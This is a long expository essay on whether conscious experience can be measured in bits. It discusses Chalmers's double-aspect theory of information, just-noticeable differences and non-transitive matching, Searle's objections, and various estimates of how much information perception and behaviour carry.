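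If the noise were part of an experience, it would affect how specific the experience is. In *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability* (2005), Benj Hellie treats noise as part of colour experience. According to the abstract, perception represents colours inexactly because of "phenomenally manifest noise". Pelling replies in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008) that Hellie has not conclusively shown that colour perception is inexact. If colour perception is inexact, a point may be the wrong model for an experience, an objection Andrew Lee makes in *Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021).

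Even so, there could be infinitely many imprecise experiences. In *Just noticeable differences*, Block imagines a perception of visual contrast so imprecise that it covers everything from 4% to 98%. A perception that covers 4.1% to 98.1% would be just as imprecise, but different. The ends of the range could vary continuously, so imprecise experiences could form a continuum just as precise ones could.

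The remaining candidate is the amount of error that can be tolerated. Shannon thought that the ear and brain implicitly determine how bad each error in speech or music is, but that they use several standards, one of which is the proportion of words a listener misunderstands. A listener who only wants to follow the words will tolerate distortion that would ruin a violin sonata, so the number of bits depends on what the listener wants to do.

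### The just-noticeable difference

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. Using it as the tolerance seems to avoid having to choose a purpose, because a person cannot use a difference they cannot detect. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner treated just-noticeable differences as equal units of sensation. Under his law, sensation is proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus's intensity. In effect, he proposed a reference measure that gives every just-noticeable step the same weight.

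The size of the step depends partly on the threshold the experimenter chooses. Hong and colleagues (2025) describe signal detection theory as a mature framework for relating thresholds to the precision of the underlying representation. In this theory, the same stimulus produces a slightly different internal response each time, so detection improves gradually as the difference grows. If a listener has to say which of two tones is louder, the experimenter might set the threshold at 75% correct answers or at 90%. With normally distributed noise, choosing 90% instead of 75% makes each step 1.9 times as large and lowers the estimated information by about 0.93 bits.

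A more serious problem is that indiscriminability is not transitive. A can match B, and B can match C, while A differs noticeably from C. In an example from Henri Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), people could not tell a weight of 10 grams from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but they could easily tell 10 from 12. Poincaré took such results to show that we cannot measure sensations in the way Fechner's law assumes.

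To count states, we have to sort them into cells so that each state belongs to exactly one. If weights that people can't tell apart always share a cell, then 10 and 11 grams share one, and so do 11 and 12. This puts 10 and 12 grams in the same cell, although people can tell them apart. Continuing the chain puts every weight into one cell, and the amount of information falls to zero. Any boundary drawn to prevent this separates two weights that nobody can tell apart.

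The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a stricter test in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). Two qualities are the same only if everything that matches one also matches the other. This relation is transitive, but it makes the cells too small. Suppose, for simplicity, that people detect every difference of 2 grams or more and no smaller one. Then 10 grams matches 10.1 grams, but 12.05 grams matches only 10.1, so 10 and 10.1 count as different. The same reasoning applies to any two different weights, however close, so the number of cells is infinite again.

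The just-noticeable difference can still serve as Kolmogorov's ε, because ε-entropy does not require separate cells. With the same threshold, three reference weights are enough to match every weight between 10 and 20 grams, which gives log2 3 = 1.58 bits. The same range also contains six weights (10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 grams) that all differ noticeably from one another, which gives log2 6 = 2.58 bits. Both counts describe the range at a certain resolution, but neither is a number of states, because one weight can match two of the chosen weights, as 11 grams matches both 10 and 12.

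### Matching and looking the same

Knowing which stimuli people can tell apart would let us count their experiences if stimuli they can't tell apart always produced the same experience. This apparently can't be right, because sameness is transitive and matching doesn't seem to be. In *Looks Non-transitive!*, Chuard and Corry describe an observer, Winifred, who cannot detect any change smaller than ε. An object in front of her changes by ¾ε and then by another ¾ε. She notices neither change, but the total change of 1½ε is large enough for her to notice. The object therefore seems to look the same at the first and second moments, and at the second and third, but not at the first and third.

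*Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (Fara 2001) argues that looking the same is always transitive. It seems a truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other. If every patch in a row of thirty running from red to yellow looked the same as the next, the truism would imply that the yellow patch at the end looks red. Fara concludes that at least two neighbouring patches must look different. She also argues, as Chuard and Corry report, that limits on discrimination cause a problem only if appearances change continuously. If an object's appearance changed in a jump between the first and third of three moments, the jump would occur either before or after the second, and the object would look different across that interval.

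Chuard and Corry reply that three patches can violate transitivity without violating the truism, because all three can look red. They also suggest that a very small change may not change experience at all. That explains why Winifred misses each change, but it makes the total change in her experience harder to explain. If neither change affects her experience, it should be the same at the end as at the beginning.

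Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, concludes, more radically, that even having the same phenomenal character is not a transitive relation. If so, experiences would not form a state space, since any two states in a state space must be either the same or different.

A more common response is that two colours can produce different experiences even when the viewer cannot tell them apart. Counting just-noticeable differences would then underestimate the number of different experiences. In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) calls this the standard response but doubts that it is coherent, because it is hard to see how two experiences could differ consciously without the person being aware of the difference. Block, however, allows that conscious perceptions may differ in ways that the person cannot access.

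Counting just-noticeable differences could also overestimate the number of distinct experiences. Two guitar strings that are very slightly out of tune produce beats, a regular alternation of loud and soft. Block points out that a listener can use the beats to detect the difference even if the strings sound the same when played separately. Similarly, people may see a difference between two adjacent colour samples because of the edge between them, but no longer see it when the samples are moved slightly apart. In such cases, people detect the difference without first having two different experiences and comparing them.

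### If experience is finite-grained

The difficulties with continuous spaces would disappear if experiences were discrete, even if the stimuli varied continuously. The light switch in Chalmers's example has countless positions but only two effects on the light. A brain could likewise turn a continuous range of wavelengths into a limited number of colour experiences.

Papineau defends a view of this kind, arguing that the visual system has two mechanisms. One classifies a single surface as having one of perhaps a hundred colours. The other compares adjacent surfaces and registers small differences, even between surfaces that the first puts in the same category. Someone looking at two slightly different shades of orange could then have exactly the same experience as someone looking at another such pair further along the scale. Most philosophers, by contrast, infer from discrimination experiments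 that people have well over a million different colour experiences.

This explains why matching is not transitive. Suppose a person looks at a series of patches from orange to yellow, one at a time. The classifying mechanism has to switch from orange to yellow somewhere, and that point is the boundary between two cells. The patches on either side may still match when viewed side by side, because the difference is too small for the comparing mechanism to detect. Belonging to the same category is transitive, so it divides the colours into cells that we can count.

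Papineau cites evidence from brain damage to support the idea that there are two mechanisms. People with cerebral achromatopsia report seeing only black, white and grey, but they can still detect a boundary between two surfaces that differ only in wavelength. Other patients can no longer see shapes but still experience hues. These cases do not show that the classifying mechanism has only a hundred or so possible outputs. When people see colours one after another, they can reliably judge only a few dozen as the same or different. That fits the idea that we have only a small number of colour experiences, but poor memory could also explain it. Papineau offers the figure of a hundred only as an illustration, and thinks the true number depends on how the brain is organised and varies from person to person.

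If a person has exactly 100 possible experiences of a single colour, all equally likely, each carries log2 100 = 6.64 bits. If they are not equally likely, each has its own finite surprisal. Neither calculation needs a reference measure or a tolerated error. But the information in an experience of two adjacent surfaces would not be exactly the sum of the amounts for each surface. Two independent categories have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations. In 100 of these, both surfaces belong to the same category, and the viewer may or may not see a difference between them, so there are at least 10,100 possible experiences of the pair.

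Even if we can experience only a finite number of colours, other experiences could still carry infinite information. Papineau contrasts colours, which we see as distinct bands, with loudness, pitch and warmth, which we experience as varying continuously. If he is right about colour and loudness really is continuous, the colour of a flashing light carries a finite number of bits, but the experience of the light together with a tone carries infinitely many.

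## Why did Chalmers build on information states and not on amounts?

Chalmers's proposal about consciousness does not depend on whether an experience of loudness carries finitely or infinitely many bits. He spends one paragraph on amounts of information and then turns to the information states themselves. He suggests that an information state is related to its amount of information as matter is related to mass. A kilogram of gold and a kilogram of water have the same mass, so mass alone does not distinguish them.

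Chalmers does not argue for this choice directly, but it follows from how he wanted to use information. He believes that even a complete physical description of a brain would not logically imply that its owner has experiences. If so, a theory of consciousness needs extra laws that connect physical states with experiences. The basic laws should be simple, and together they should let us predict exactly which experience accompanies a given brain state. A law about numbers of bits could not do that, because very different experiences can carry the same number of bits.

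### Information spaces

Chalmers defines an information space as an abstract set of states and the relations of difference between them. The simplest useful space has two states, each defined only by its difference from the other, so it doesn't matter whether we label them 0 and 1 or A and B.

A space can be more complex because its states differ from one another in a more complex pattern, which Chalmers calls its relational structure. In a continuous space, for example, some states lie between others. A space can also be more complex because of its combinatorial structure, in which each state consists of several elements, each with its own subspace, as a ten-digit message consists of ten digits. Many spaces have both kinds of complexity. A sound wave, for example, has a continuous series of elements, one for each moment, and each can take any value in a continuous range.

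The amount of information does not reflect either kind of structure. Each of these spaces has 1,024 states, so if the states are equally likely, each state carries 10 bits:

| Space | Number of elements | States of each element |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of ten binary digits | 10 | 2, simply different |
| Messages of five letters from A to D | 5 | 4, simply different |
| Brightness levels of a lamp | 1 | 1,024, in order from dim to bright |

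Chalmers presents his information spaces as a development of Shannon's idea, but they specify how states resemble one another, not how probable they are. Shannon's formula uses only the probabilities. In summarizing Shannon, Chalmers assigns log2 n bits to any state among n, which is right only if the states are equally likely.

The comparison with matter and mass is only approximate, because the amount of information in a playing card depends on the alternatives to it, while the mass of a lump of gold does not.

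### Earlier distinctions between information and its amount

Shannon had also looked for a way to describe information other than by a number. In *The lattice theory of information* (1953), he wrote that a single concept of information could hardly serve every application. He was concerned with systems that have several information sources, where an engineer needs to know whether two sources supply the same information or only the same amount.

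Riess explains in *Lattice Theory of Information* that Shannon arranged random processes in a lattice, a kind of ordering, and that the construction works wherever conditional entropy can be defined. One variable ranks above another if it completely determines the other, and two variables count as the same if each determines the other. The distance between variables X and Y is H(X|Y) + H(Y|X).

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a lamp lights whenever the first coin lands heads. The lamp and both coins each have an entropy of 1 bit. The distance between the lamp and the first coin is zero, because each determines the other. The distance between the two coins is 2 bits, because they are independent. A lamp that lit for tails would also be at distance zero from the first coin, so the lattice represents which outcomes a variable distinguishes, but not which value it takes for each outcome.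 Chalmers's theory needs those values too, since it has to distinguish an experience of red from one of green.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, distinguished selective from structural information in work collected in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969). Selective information is Shannon's quantity. Structural information concerns the form of a representation, such as how many features of a picture can vary independently. This is close to Chalmers's combinatorial structure, although MacKay's measure of it is still a count.

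### Finding information in brains and in experiences

Information spaces are abstract, so Chalmers has to explain when a brain or an experience realises one. For physical things, he uses Bateson's slogan that information is a difference that makes a difference. A light switch has countless positions, but they count as only two states because they have only two effects. The effects also determine the structure of the space. Turning a dimmer knob changes the brightness continuously, so the knob realises a continuous space. Positions that produce the same brightness count as one state, and the knob's colour does not count. Each location on a compact disc affects the player separately, so the disc realises a combinatorial space with a two-state subspace for each location.

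Chalmers thinks this criterion was already implicit in Shannon's theory, and he quotes MacKay's remark that "information is as information does". In Shannon's diagram of a communication system, a transmitter turns messages into signals. If two physical states of the source always produce the same signal, they count as the same message, so the set of messages depends on which differences the transmitter can pass on.

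Chalmers holds that the similarities and differences between experiences are enough to place them in a space, without a causal test. Simple colour experiences form a three-dimensional space, in which an experience of a particular red is one location and an experience of a particular green is another. The experience of looking at a picture also has combinatorial structure. It has at least a two-dimensional continuum of elements, each with its own location in colour space.

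A brain state's place in an information space depends on what the state causes, whereas an experience's place depends on what the experience is like. Because these criteria are independent, the claim that brain states and experiences share the same space is substantial.

### The double-aspect principle

Chalmers makes this claim in his double-aspect principle. Whenever an experience realises an information state, the brain process underlying the experience realises the same state. The principle is weaker in the other direction. For at least some physically realised spaces, whenever a physical system realises a state in the space, an experience realises that state too.

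In support, Chalmers points to what people can do with their experiences. They can say which of two colours is darker and match objects by colour, so the visual cortex must pass on differences that correspond to the differences between the experiences. They can also answer separate questions about the colour at each place in the visual field, so the brain must have a separate subspace for each place. The brain might spread the information about each place across the cortex, as a hologram does, rather than keep each subspace in its own group of neurons.

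This evidence does not establish an exact match, because it covers only differences that people can report or act on. Block allows that there may be others. Chalmers also says that the brain states underlying two indistinguishable experiences have the same relevant effects. If "indistinguishable" means that a person cannot tell the two apart, this claim faces the same problem as Poincaré's weights, because a person may be unable to tell A from B or B from C but still be able to tell A from C.

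The principle also has to fit two broader claims in Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). The first, structural coherence, is that the structure of experience corresponds to the structure of the information available for controlling behaviour. The second, organisational invariance, is that two systems with the same detailed causal organisation have the same kind of experiences, whatever the systems are made of.

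Chalmers defends organisational invariance with a thought experiment in which surgeons install a silicon circuit beside a small part of someone's brain, with a switch to select which one is in use. The circuit has exactly the same causal role as the neurons. If flipping the switch turned an experience of red into one of blue, the person could not notice the change, because everything that affects later thought and behaviour would stay the same. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept. Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, replies that the argument assumes its conclusion, that experience cannot change unless the causal organisation does.

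Structural coherence rules out a law about amounts of information, because a single number has no structure that could correspond to the structure of experience. Organisational invariance alone would not rule it out. A silicon copy of a brain would have as many states as the original, and if those states had the same probabilities, it would carry the same number of bits.

### How many pairings are possible?

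Matching the number of bits would not determine which brain state goes with which experience. Suppose a person can experience eight shades of grey, from black to white, and a different brain state underlies each. If the shades are equally likely, each experience and each brain state carries 3 bits. A law that required only equal amounts would allow any of the 8! = 40,320 ways of pairing the brain states with the shades. It would also allow pairing the same brain states with eight equally likely smells.

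Now suppose the effects of the brain states place them in a line, like the shades, and the pairing has to preserve this order. Only two of the 40,320 pairings remain, one the reverse of the other. If the states formed a circle, as hues do, 16 pairings would remain. In either case, the brain states and the experiences carry equal amounts of information if they have the same probabilities, but equal amounts don't imply a shared space.

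Even so, the structure does not determine a single pairing of brain states with experiences. The black and white ends of the line have the same relations to the other shades, in reverse order, so "the same location" could mean either end. In a space with only two states, the principle would require only that different brain states go with different experiences. Chalmers lists this among his open questions and suggests that the theory may need further laws or constants to determine which way round a space appears in experience. He also thinks that an experience of red has an intrinsic nature beyond its location in a space, so it is a further question whether any structure could determine its character.

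### Why people say that colours have a quality

Chalmers arrived at his view by thinking about people's judgments that they are conscious and that consciousness is strange. He thinks cognitive science could in principle explain these judgments without mentioning experience. But it would be an odd coincidence if that explanation had nothing to do with the basis of the experiences the judgments are about. He therefore asked which features of the brain might explain the judgments and whether the same features might underlie experience.

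His main example is colour vision. Three kinds of cone cell in the eye respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, and most of the detail in the light is lost at this stage. The visual system then turns the responses into values on three axes, perhaps red–green, yellow–blue and light–dark. Later processes, including those that produce speech, receive a location in this three-dimensional space but have no access to the original wavelengths or the activity of individual neurons.

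Suppose someone asks a system of this kind how a red thing differs from a green one. It cannot answer in terms of wavelengths or firing rates. It can say how similar the colours are, for example that orange is more like red than like green, but it cannot say what the difference consists of. Chalmers thinks it would naturally report that the two states just differ in quality, that it knows this without inference, and that it cannot put the quality into words. People describe their own colour experiences in much the same way.

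This explanation depends on the system having access to its own location in the space, not on how many other locations there are, so the amount of information plays no part in it. A system that could distinguish a thousand times as many colours would carry about 10 more bits per colour, but it would be no better at explaining how the colours differ.

One objection is that the system might report hunches instead. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Similarly, the system might report that the word "red" had just popped into its head. Chalmers replies that this design would be inefficient, especially in activities like tennis, where a player has to react to what they see without first forming a judgment. He only needs to show that direct access is one reasonable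 design. Blindsight still suggests that getting information about a stimulus is not enough to make a person attribute a quality to it, so the kind of access must matter.

The step from judgments to experience is the least secure. Chalmers says readers may imagine the explanation applying to a zombie, a hypothetical being physically like a person but without experiences. Someone could therefore accept his whole account of the judgments and conclude that there is nothing else to explain. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks the existence of experience is more certain than any theory. For readers who agree with him on that, the argument gives a reason to look for the basis of experience in information states, but it does not show that the basis is there.

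### What are the two aspects aspects of?

On the most cautious reading of the principle, information is just a useful way to describe the structure that brain processes and experiences share. Chalmers also explores a more ambitious reading. Physics describes which values mass and charge can take and how they affect other things, but not what they are in themselves. Some physicists have suggested that the physical world fundamentally consists of information, an idea John Wheeler called "it from bit".

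Chalmers calls a world of pure information "strangely beautiful" but doubts that it makes sense. If two states differ, it seems they must differ in some quality. Two basic physical properties might also have the same range of values, and something beyond information would then have to distinguish them.

He suggests that the missing ingredient might be experience, or a simpler property that gives rise to it. In his slogan, "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." But basic physical properties belong to things like electrons, and a person's experience does not seem to be a collection of billions of tiny experiences. Chalmers speculates that the tiny experiences might combine according to the information they realise together rather than their positions in space. He regards this problem as the hardest for the ambitious reading and leaves it unsolved.

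### Is a thermostat conscious?

Information states are physically realised wherever one thing affects another, so if every such state had a phenomenal aspect, experience would be almost everywhere. Chalmers considers a thermostat with three states: one turns on the heating, one turns on the cooling, and one does neither. On the unrestricted version of his principle, it would have three possible experiences. We might imagine these as all-black, all-white and all-grey visual fields, but he warns that even this gives them too much structure.

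He argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. Mice probably have experiences, though simpler ones than ours, and fish and slugs may have simpler ones still. He sees no obvious point between mice and thermostats at which experience would disappear. A rule that made a system with n elements unconscious and one with n + 1 elements conscious would seem arbitrary. He also doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases the way baldness does. But a threshold can exist without being obvious, just as water has a freezing point that someone who had only seen warm water could not have guessed.

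Searle, who regards consciousness as a biological process like digestion, considers the conscious thermostat a reason to reject Chalmers's theory. He argues that brains cause consciousness through specific neurobiological processes, and that anything else that caused it would need equivalent powers. He adds that "thermostat" does not name a kind of physical object, since a metal strip, a column of mercury, or a person who watches a thermometer and works the furnace can each serve as one.

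Chalmers replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1997 that Searle had not shown that simple systems lack what consciousness requires. In a longer reply on his website, Chalmers argued that if brains are the only systems we know to be conscious, we should be agnostic about whether thermostats are conscious rather than rule it out. He also denied having endorsed panpsychism, the view that some consciousness is associated with everything. Searle found this astonishing because so much of the book defends the idea. The book's wording supports Chalmers, since it applies the principle to "at least some" physically realised spaces and considers both a restricted and an unrestricted version.

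The restricted version still needs a restriction, and Chalmers is not satisfied with any of his candidates:

- **Global control.** Perhaps information has a phenomenal aspect only if it is directly available for controlling behaviour as a whole. This fits human experience well, but he thinks it is too vague for a basic law.
- **Amplification.** Perhaps the information has to make a large difference to later events, and a larger difference means a more intense experience. But plenty of amplified information does not seem to be conscious.
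- **Kinds of causation.** Perhaps only active processes count, so that a thermostat has no experiences while its state stays constant. But physics may not distinguish active from passive causation at a basic level.

Requiring a minimum number of bits would not help either. A compact disc holds billions of bits, but Chalmers thinks any experience associated with its player would be only a "flat" structure of bits, quite unlike a mind.

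### Which causal pathway counts?

The principle also faces a problem within a single brain. Suppose one area of the visual cortex affects two pathways. The first distinguishes 128 hues and is used for matching colours, while the second distinguishes 8 and is used for naming them. If the states in each space are equally likely, the same brain state carries 7 bits relative to the first pathway and 3 bits relative to the second. It also realises a different information state relative to each, so a principle built on states instead of amounts still depends on the choice of space.

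If both spaces had a phenomenal aspect, there would be two sets of colour experiences where we normally assume one. Chalmers recognises that, because of slightly different pathways, his own head could contain many slightly different subjects. He finds this harder to believe than a conscious thermostat, and it is one reason he suspects that the principle needs a restriction.

Chalmers says that if all information has a phenomenal aspect, then information the brain processes unconsciously would have one too, but the experiences would belong to some other subject. The person's own experiences would correspond to the information available for global control and report. He leaves the exact criterion open, which makes the principle hard to test. If researchers failed to find the structure of colour experience along one pathway, a defender could always suggest another.

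### Does information need an observer?

Searle raised a different objection in the May 1997 exchange in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that specific information exists only relative to observers. In his view, tree rings are information about a tree's age only to someone who can interpret them, and a device is a thermostat only to someone who can use it as one. Without observers, he argued, everything contains some information or other, and the concept becomes empty. In a later letter to the Review, he made an exception for the information in a conscious mind, but described the information in books, computers and temperature gauges as derived from minds. If he is right, information cannot explain consciousness, because it already depends on consciousness.

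Chalmers replied that the information a system realises is an objective fact about it. Everything has mass, but the concept of mass is still useful, because the sun's powerful gravity depends on how much mass the sun has. A theory of consciousness would likewise appeal to the specific information in a system. The metal strip in a thermostat bends and turns on the heating whether or not anyone regards it as a thermostat. Searle's tree-ring example concerns what the rings mean, and Chalmers, like Shannon, leaves meaning out.

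Searle had made a similar claim about computation, that under a suitable interpretation even his wall runs the word processor WordStar. Chalmers answers that a physical system implements a computation only if its parts reliably cause one another to change as the computation's rules require. For a computation with 1,000 elements, each with ten possible states, he puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states has the right causal relations at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

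In *Information Theories of Consciousness*, Gamez develops the objection with an example from a computer's memory. He lists 24 voltages and counts those above 0.75 volts as 1 and the others as 0. If he divides the digits into groups of eight and reads them in the standard code for letters, they spell "red". With a threshold of 0.55 volts, groups of six and a different code, the same voltages spell "blue". Gamez calls each such combination of measurement and interpretation an interface. Once someone has chosen an interface, the physical system determines the result, but there is no information without an interface.

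Gamez concludes from this that the pattern cannot be what distinguishes a conscious brain from an unconscious one, because someone with a custom-made interface could read the same pattern from both. He also concludes that the information cannot cause anything, including people's reports of their experiences, because changing the interface makes no difference to what the computer does.

Chalmers's causal criterion answers much of this. If the circuit that reads the memory switches at 0.75 volts, then voltages of 0.5 and 0.7 have the same effect on it, so the threshold of 0.55 volts does not separate two information states. The codes for letters are irrelevant because information states, in Chalmers's sense, have no meaning. An observer also cannot read whatever pattern they like into an unconscious brain, because the pattern has to correspond to differences in what the brain's states cause.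 The voltages themselves have effects, and the information state only classifies them by those effects.

Gamez considers the possibility that the interface lies inside the system, with one part reading information from another. He objects that it would be unclear where the information is, and that nobody has explained how to measure it without an external interface. But needing an external interface does not show that the information depends on an observer, just as needing a thermometer does not show that temperature does. The uncertainty about location is more serious, because it is another form of the problem of pathways. The memory affects the circuit that reads it, but it also warms the air around it, and each pathway gives a different information space. Both spaces are objective, but the causal facts do not explain why only one of them should have a phenomenal aspect.

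A similar dispute arose in 2013 over integrated information theory, when the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote to The New York Review of Books that their theory measures information from the system's own perspective, not an observer's. Searle replied that even if they could define such information, they would still have to explain why a system that had it should feel anything. The same question applies to Chalmers's principle. Chalmers answers that the principle is a candidate for a basic law, which nothing more basic explains. The reason to accept it would have to be that it correctly predicts people's experiences.

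### Chalmers's later view

Chalmers acknowledges that the principle does not yet make such predictions. He thinks its real problem is that it is "too unspecific". No one can use it to work out exactly what a person experiences from the physical facts about their brain, and he has applied it mostly to simple perceptions such as colour. It is not clear how to extend it to complex emotions or to thought, or how it would explain why a person's sights and sounds belong to one subject. At the end of the chapter, he writes that the key to a fundamental theory probably lies elsewhere.

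Chalmers had already called the principle "extremely speculative" in 1995. In his reply to Searle, posted on his own website, he wrote that he was not committed to it and repeated that it was more likely wrong than right. He still held that a system realises information as a matter of objective fact, and that the principle implies panpsychism only if it applies to all information.

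## How many bits does an experience contain?

Chalmers set amounts of information aside, but other researchers have tried to calculate how much information people take in, act on or experience. Their answers range from about 2 bits to about 200,000, and some are amounts per second:

| What the researchers measured or counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tones that a listener can identify by pitch | Mutual information between tones and answers | about 2.5 bits |
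| Smells that people can distinguish | log2 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Colours that people can distinguish | log2 2.3 million | 21.1 bits |
| Stable states of a model brain | log2 10^11 | 36.5 bits |
| One moment of input to all the senses | Sum over five senses | 175,400 bits |
| English text from a fast typist | 10 characters per second × 1 bit | 10 bits per second |

The figures differ mainly because the researchers chose different sets of alternatives, assumed different probabilities, and measured information at different points between the senses and behaviour.

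### Identifying and distinguishing

The lowest figures come from George Miller's "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two" (1956), which reviewed experiments on how well people identify single stimuli. In one experiment, listeners identified tones of different pitches by their assigned numbers. They never confused two or three tones, but with fourteen they made many mistakes. As the experimenter added tones, the mutual information between tones and answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. The limit was about 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line.

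The limits rise when stimuli differ in several ways at once. In another experiment that Miller reviewed, sounds varied in six respects, such as pitch, loudness and location, with five possible values for each. This gave 5^6 = 15,625 different sounds, or 13.9 bits, of which listeners transmitted 7.2.

People can distinguish far more stimuli than they can identify. Pointer and Attridge estimated in 1998 that there are about 2.3 million discernible colours, which gives 21.1 bits if all are equally likely. When people see colours one after another, they can reliably tell only a few dozen apart, which gives about 5 bits. The larger figure assumes ideal conditions for comparing two samples, and the smaller one also depends on memory. Neither is necessarily the number of experiences, since just-noticeable differences can underestimate or overestimate it.

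Estimates for smell vary even more. *Is Consciousness Computable?* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014) uses 10,000 distinguishable smells, or 13.3 bits. An experiment published the same year, which tested people on mixtures of odorous molecules, led to an extrapolated estimate of at least a trillion smells, or about 40 bits. Gerkin and Castro showed in 2015 that small changes in the assumptions behind this extrapolation change the estimate by many orders of magnitude. People also encounter some smells, such as coffee, more often than others, so the average information per smell would be lower even if the count were right.

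Maguire and colleagues also adapt a thought experiment by Tononi. A candle factory buys a detector that distinguishes a million smells. Each of its responses carries 19.9 bits, more than the 13.3 they assign to a human. They conclude that the detector has no experience of chocolate, because it would respond to chocolate in exactly the same way if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries from its database. If they are right, distinguishing many states is not enough for experience, and we can't tell whether a device experiences smells from the number of bits it carries about them.

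### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second. They divide the information that a person needs for a task by the time taken:

| Task | Information | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters, about 1 bit each | 1 s | 10 bits/s |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 4.3 × 10^19 positions, or 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 bits/s |
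| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 52! orders, or 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 bits/s |
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 bits/s |

Slow fingers could explain the rate for typing, but not a similar rate for inspecting the cube, because inspection involves almost no movement.

Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. They call the ratio of sensory input to behaviour, roughly 100 million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio depends on where one measures the input. They put the limit for the optic nerve at about 100 million bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the signal. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reproduces an older table that gives 10 million bits per second for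 vision and at most about 40 for conscious processing.

The output figure depends on the probabilities assigned to each possible output. Zheng and Meister assign 1 bit to each typed character because English is so predictable. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits and the same typist would produce 47.5 bits per second. The same is true of speech. One study of 17 languages found a rate of about 39 bits per second, while *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives about 13 for English conversation. The lower estimate uses a language model to predict each word from the preceding conversation, and more predictable words carry less information.

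The task determines which differences count. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist strikes each key, because it makes no difference to the text. On a piano, the same variation would change the music, so it would count as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) interprets the 10 bits as the uncertainty that a person removes each second about the outcome of a given task. A narrower function can have a lower rate. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a rate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the ability to select and prioritize information.

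Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports their view that most of a person's information throughput goes into controlling movement. This would raise the figure for behaviour but not necessarily for experience, since the additional processing is unconscious.

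A rate of behaviour is a poor measure of the information in an experience. Someone who looks at a painting for a minute may learn almost nothing new in the last ten seconds, but still sees the whole painting. At 10 bits per second, a tenth of a second of experience would contain a single bit, enough to distinguish only two equally likely experiences. Dreams are also experiences, though a sleeper hardly behaves at all. Zheng and Meister leave out dreaming because they do not know how to define its throughput.

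### Tegmark's 37 bits

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark starts from the brain's storage capacity instead of behaviour. He models the brain as a Hopfield network, a set of connected on/off units whose activity settles into one of its stable patterns, called attractors. With a simple learning rule, n units can store at most about 0.14n patterns. For 10^11 neurons, that is 14 billion patterns, and specifying one of them takes 33.7 bits. Tegmark drops the factor of 0.14 and rounds the result to 37 bits. The difference is small because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so doubling the number of neurons would add only one bit.

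Tegmark follows Tononi in holding that a conscious system must integrate its information, so that no division of the system leaves two nearly independent parts. At best, the network could integrate all 37 bits. But an experience seems to contain vastly more, which Tegmark calls the "integration paradox". He considers three ways out:

1. The brain encodes information more efficiently than a Hopfield network. Random codes could in theory integrate about 5 × 10^10 bits, but describing a network that used them would take far more information than all the particles in the universe could encode.
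2. People are aware of much less than they think.
3. The definition of integrated information is wrong or incomplete.

Tegmark's later calculations support the third. When he applies his definition of integrated information to quantum states, no system of any size can have more than about a quarter of a bit, and he thinks people are clearly aware of more than that.

The colour estimate leads to the same conflict without relying on how rich experience seems. If a person can have 2.3 million different colour experiences, and any two can occur side by side, a pair of colours already carries 42 bits. One could reply that nobody sees both colours that precisely at once.

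A more basic problem is that Tegmark counts only stored patterns. People constantly see new scenes, for which a memory network has no stored pattern. The count also treats the brain as a single network. Ten separate networks of 10^10 neurons each would allow far more combinations of patterns, about 304 bits in total. Tegmark would not accept that total as the content of one experience, because independent networks are not integrated. So the 37-bit figure depends as much on his theory of consciousness as on the number of neurons.

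### Adding up the senses

At the other extreme, Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, adds up the information in a "stimulus frame", the smallest unit of sensation that a person can consciously distinguish. For vision, Knight starts with a high-definition video frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, or about 50 million bits. Video compression reduces this to about 267,000 bits without a visible loss of quality. Knight divides that by roughly ten to allow for other limits of perception, which gives 25,000. For touch, he divides the skin into 15,000 patches and assigns 10 bits to each, or 150,000 bits. Hearing adds 320 bits, and smell and taste add 40 each. The total is 175,400 bits, which Knight rounds to about 200,000.

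Touch makes up most of the total only because Knight treats vision and touch differently. Video compression works because neighbouring pixels, and successive frames, usually resemble each other. The figure for touch is a simple sum, as if each patch of skin were independent of its neighbours. Knight's allowances reduce the visual figure by a factor of about 2,000. The same reduction applied to touch would leave only 75 bits for touch and about 25,500 for the whole frame. People could feel a touch on any of the 15,000 patches, but that doesn't mean they feel all of them at once.

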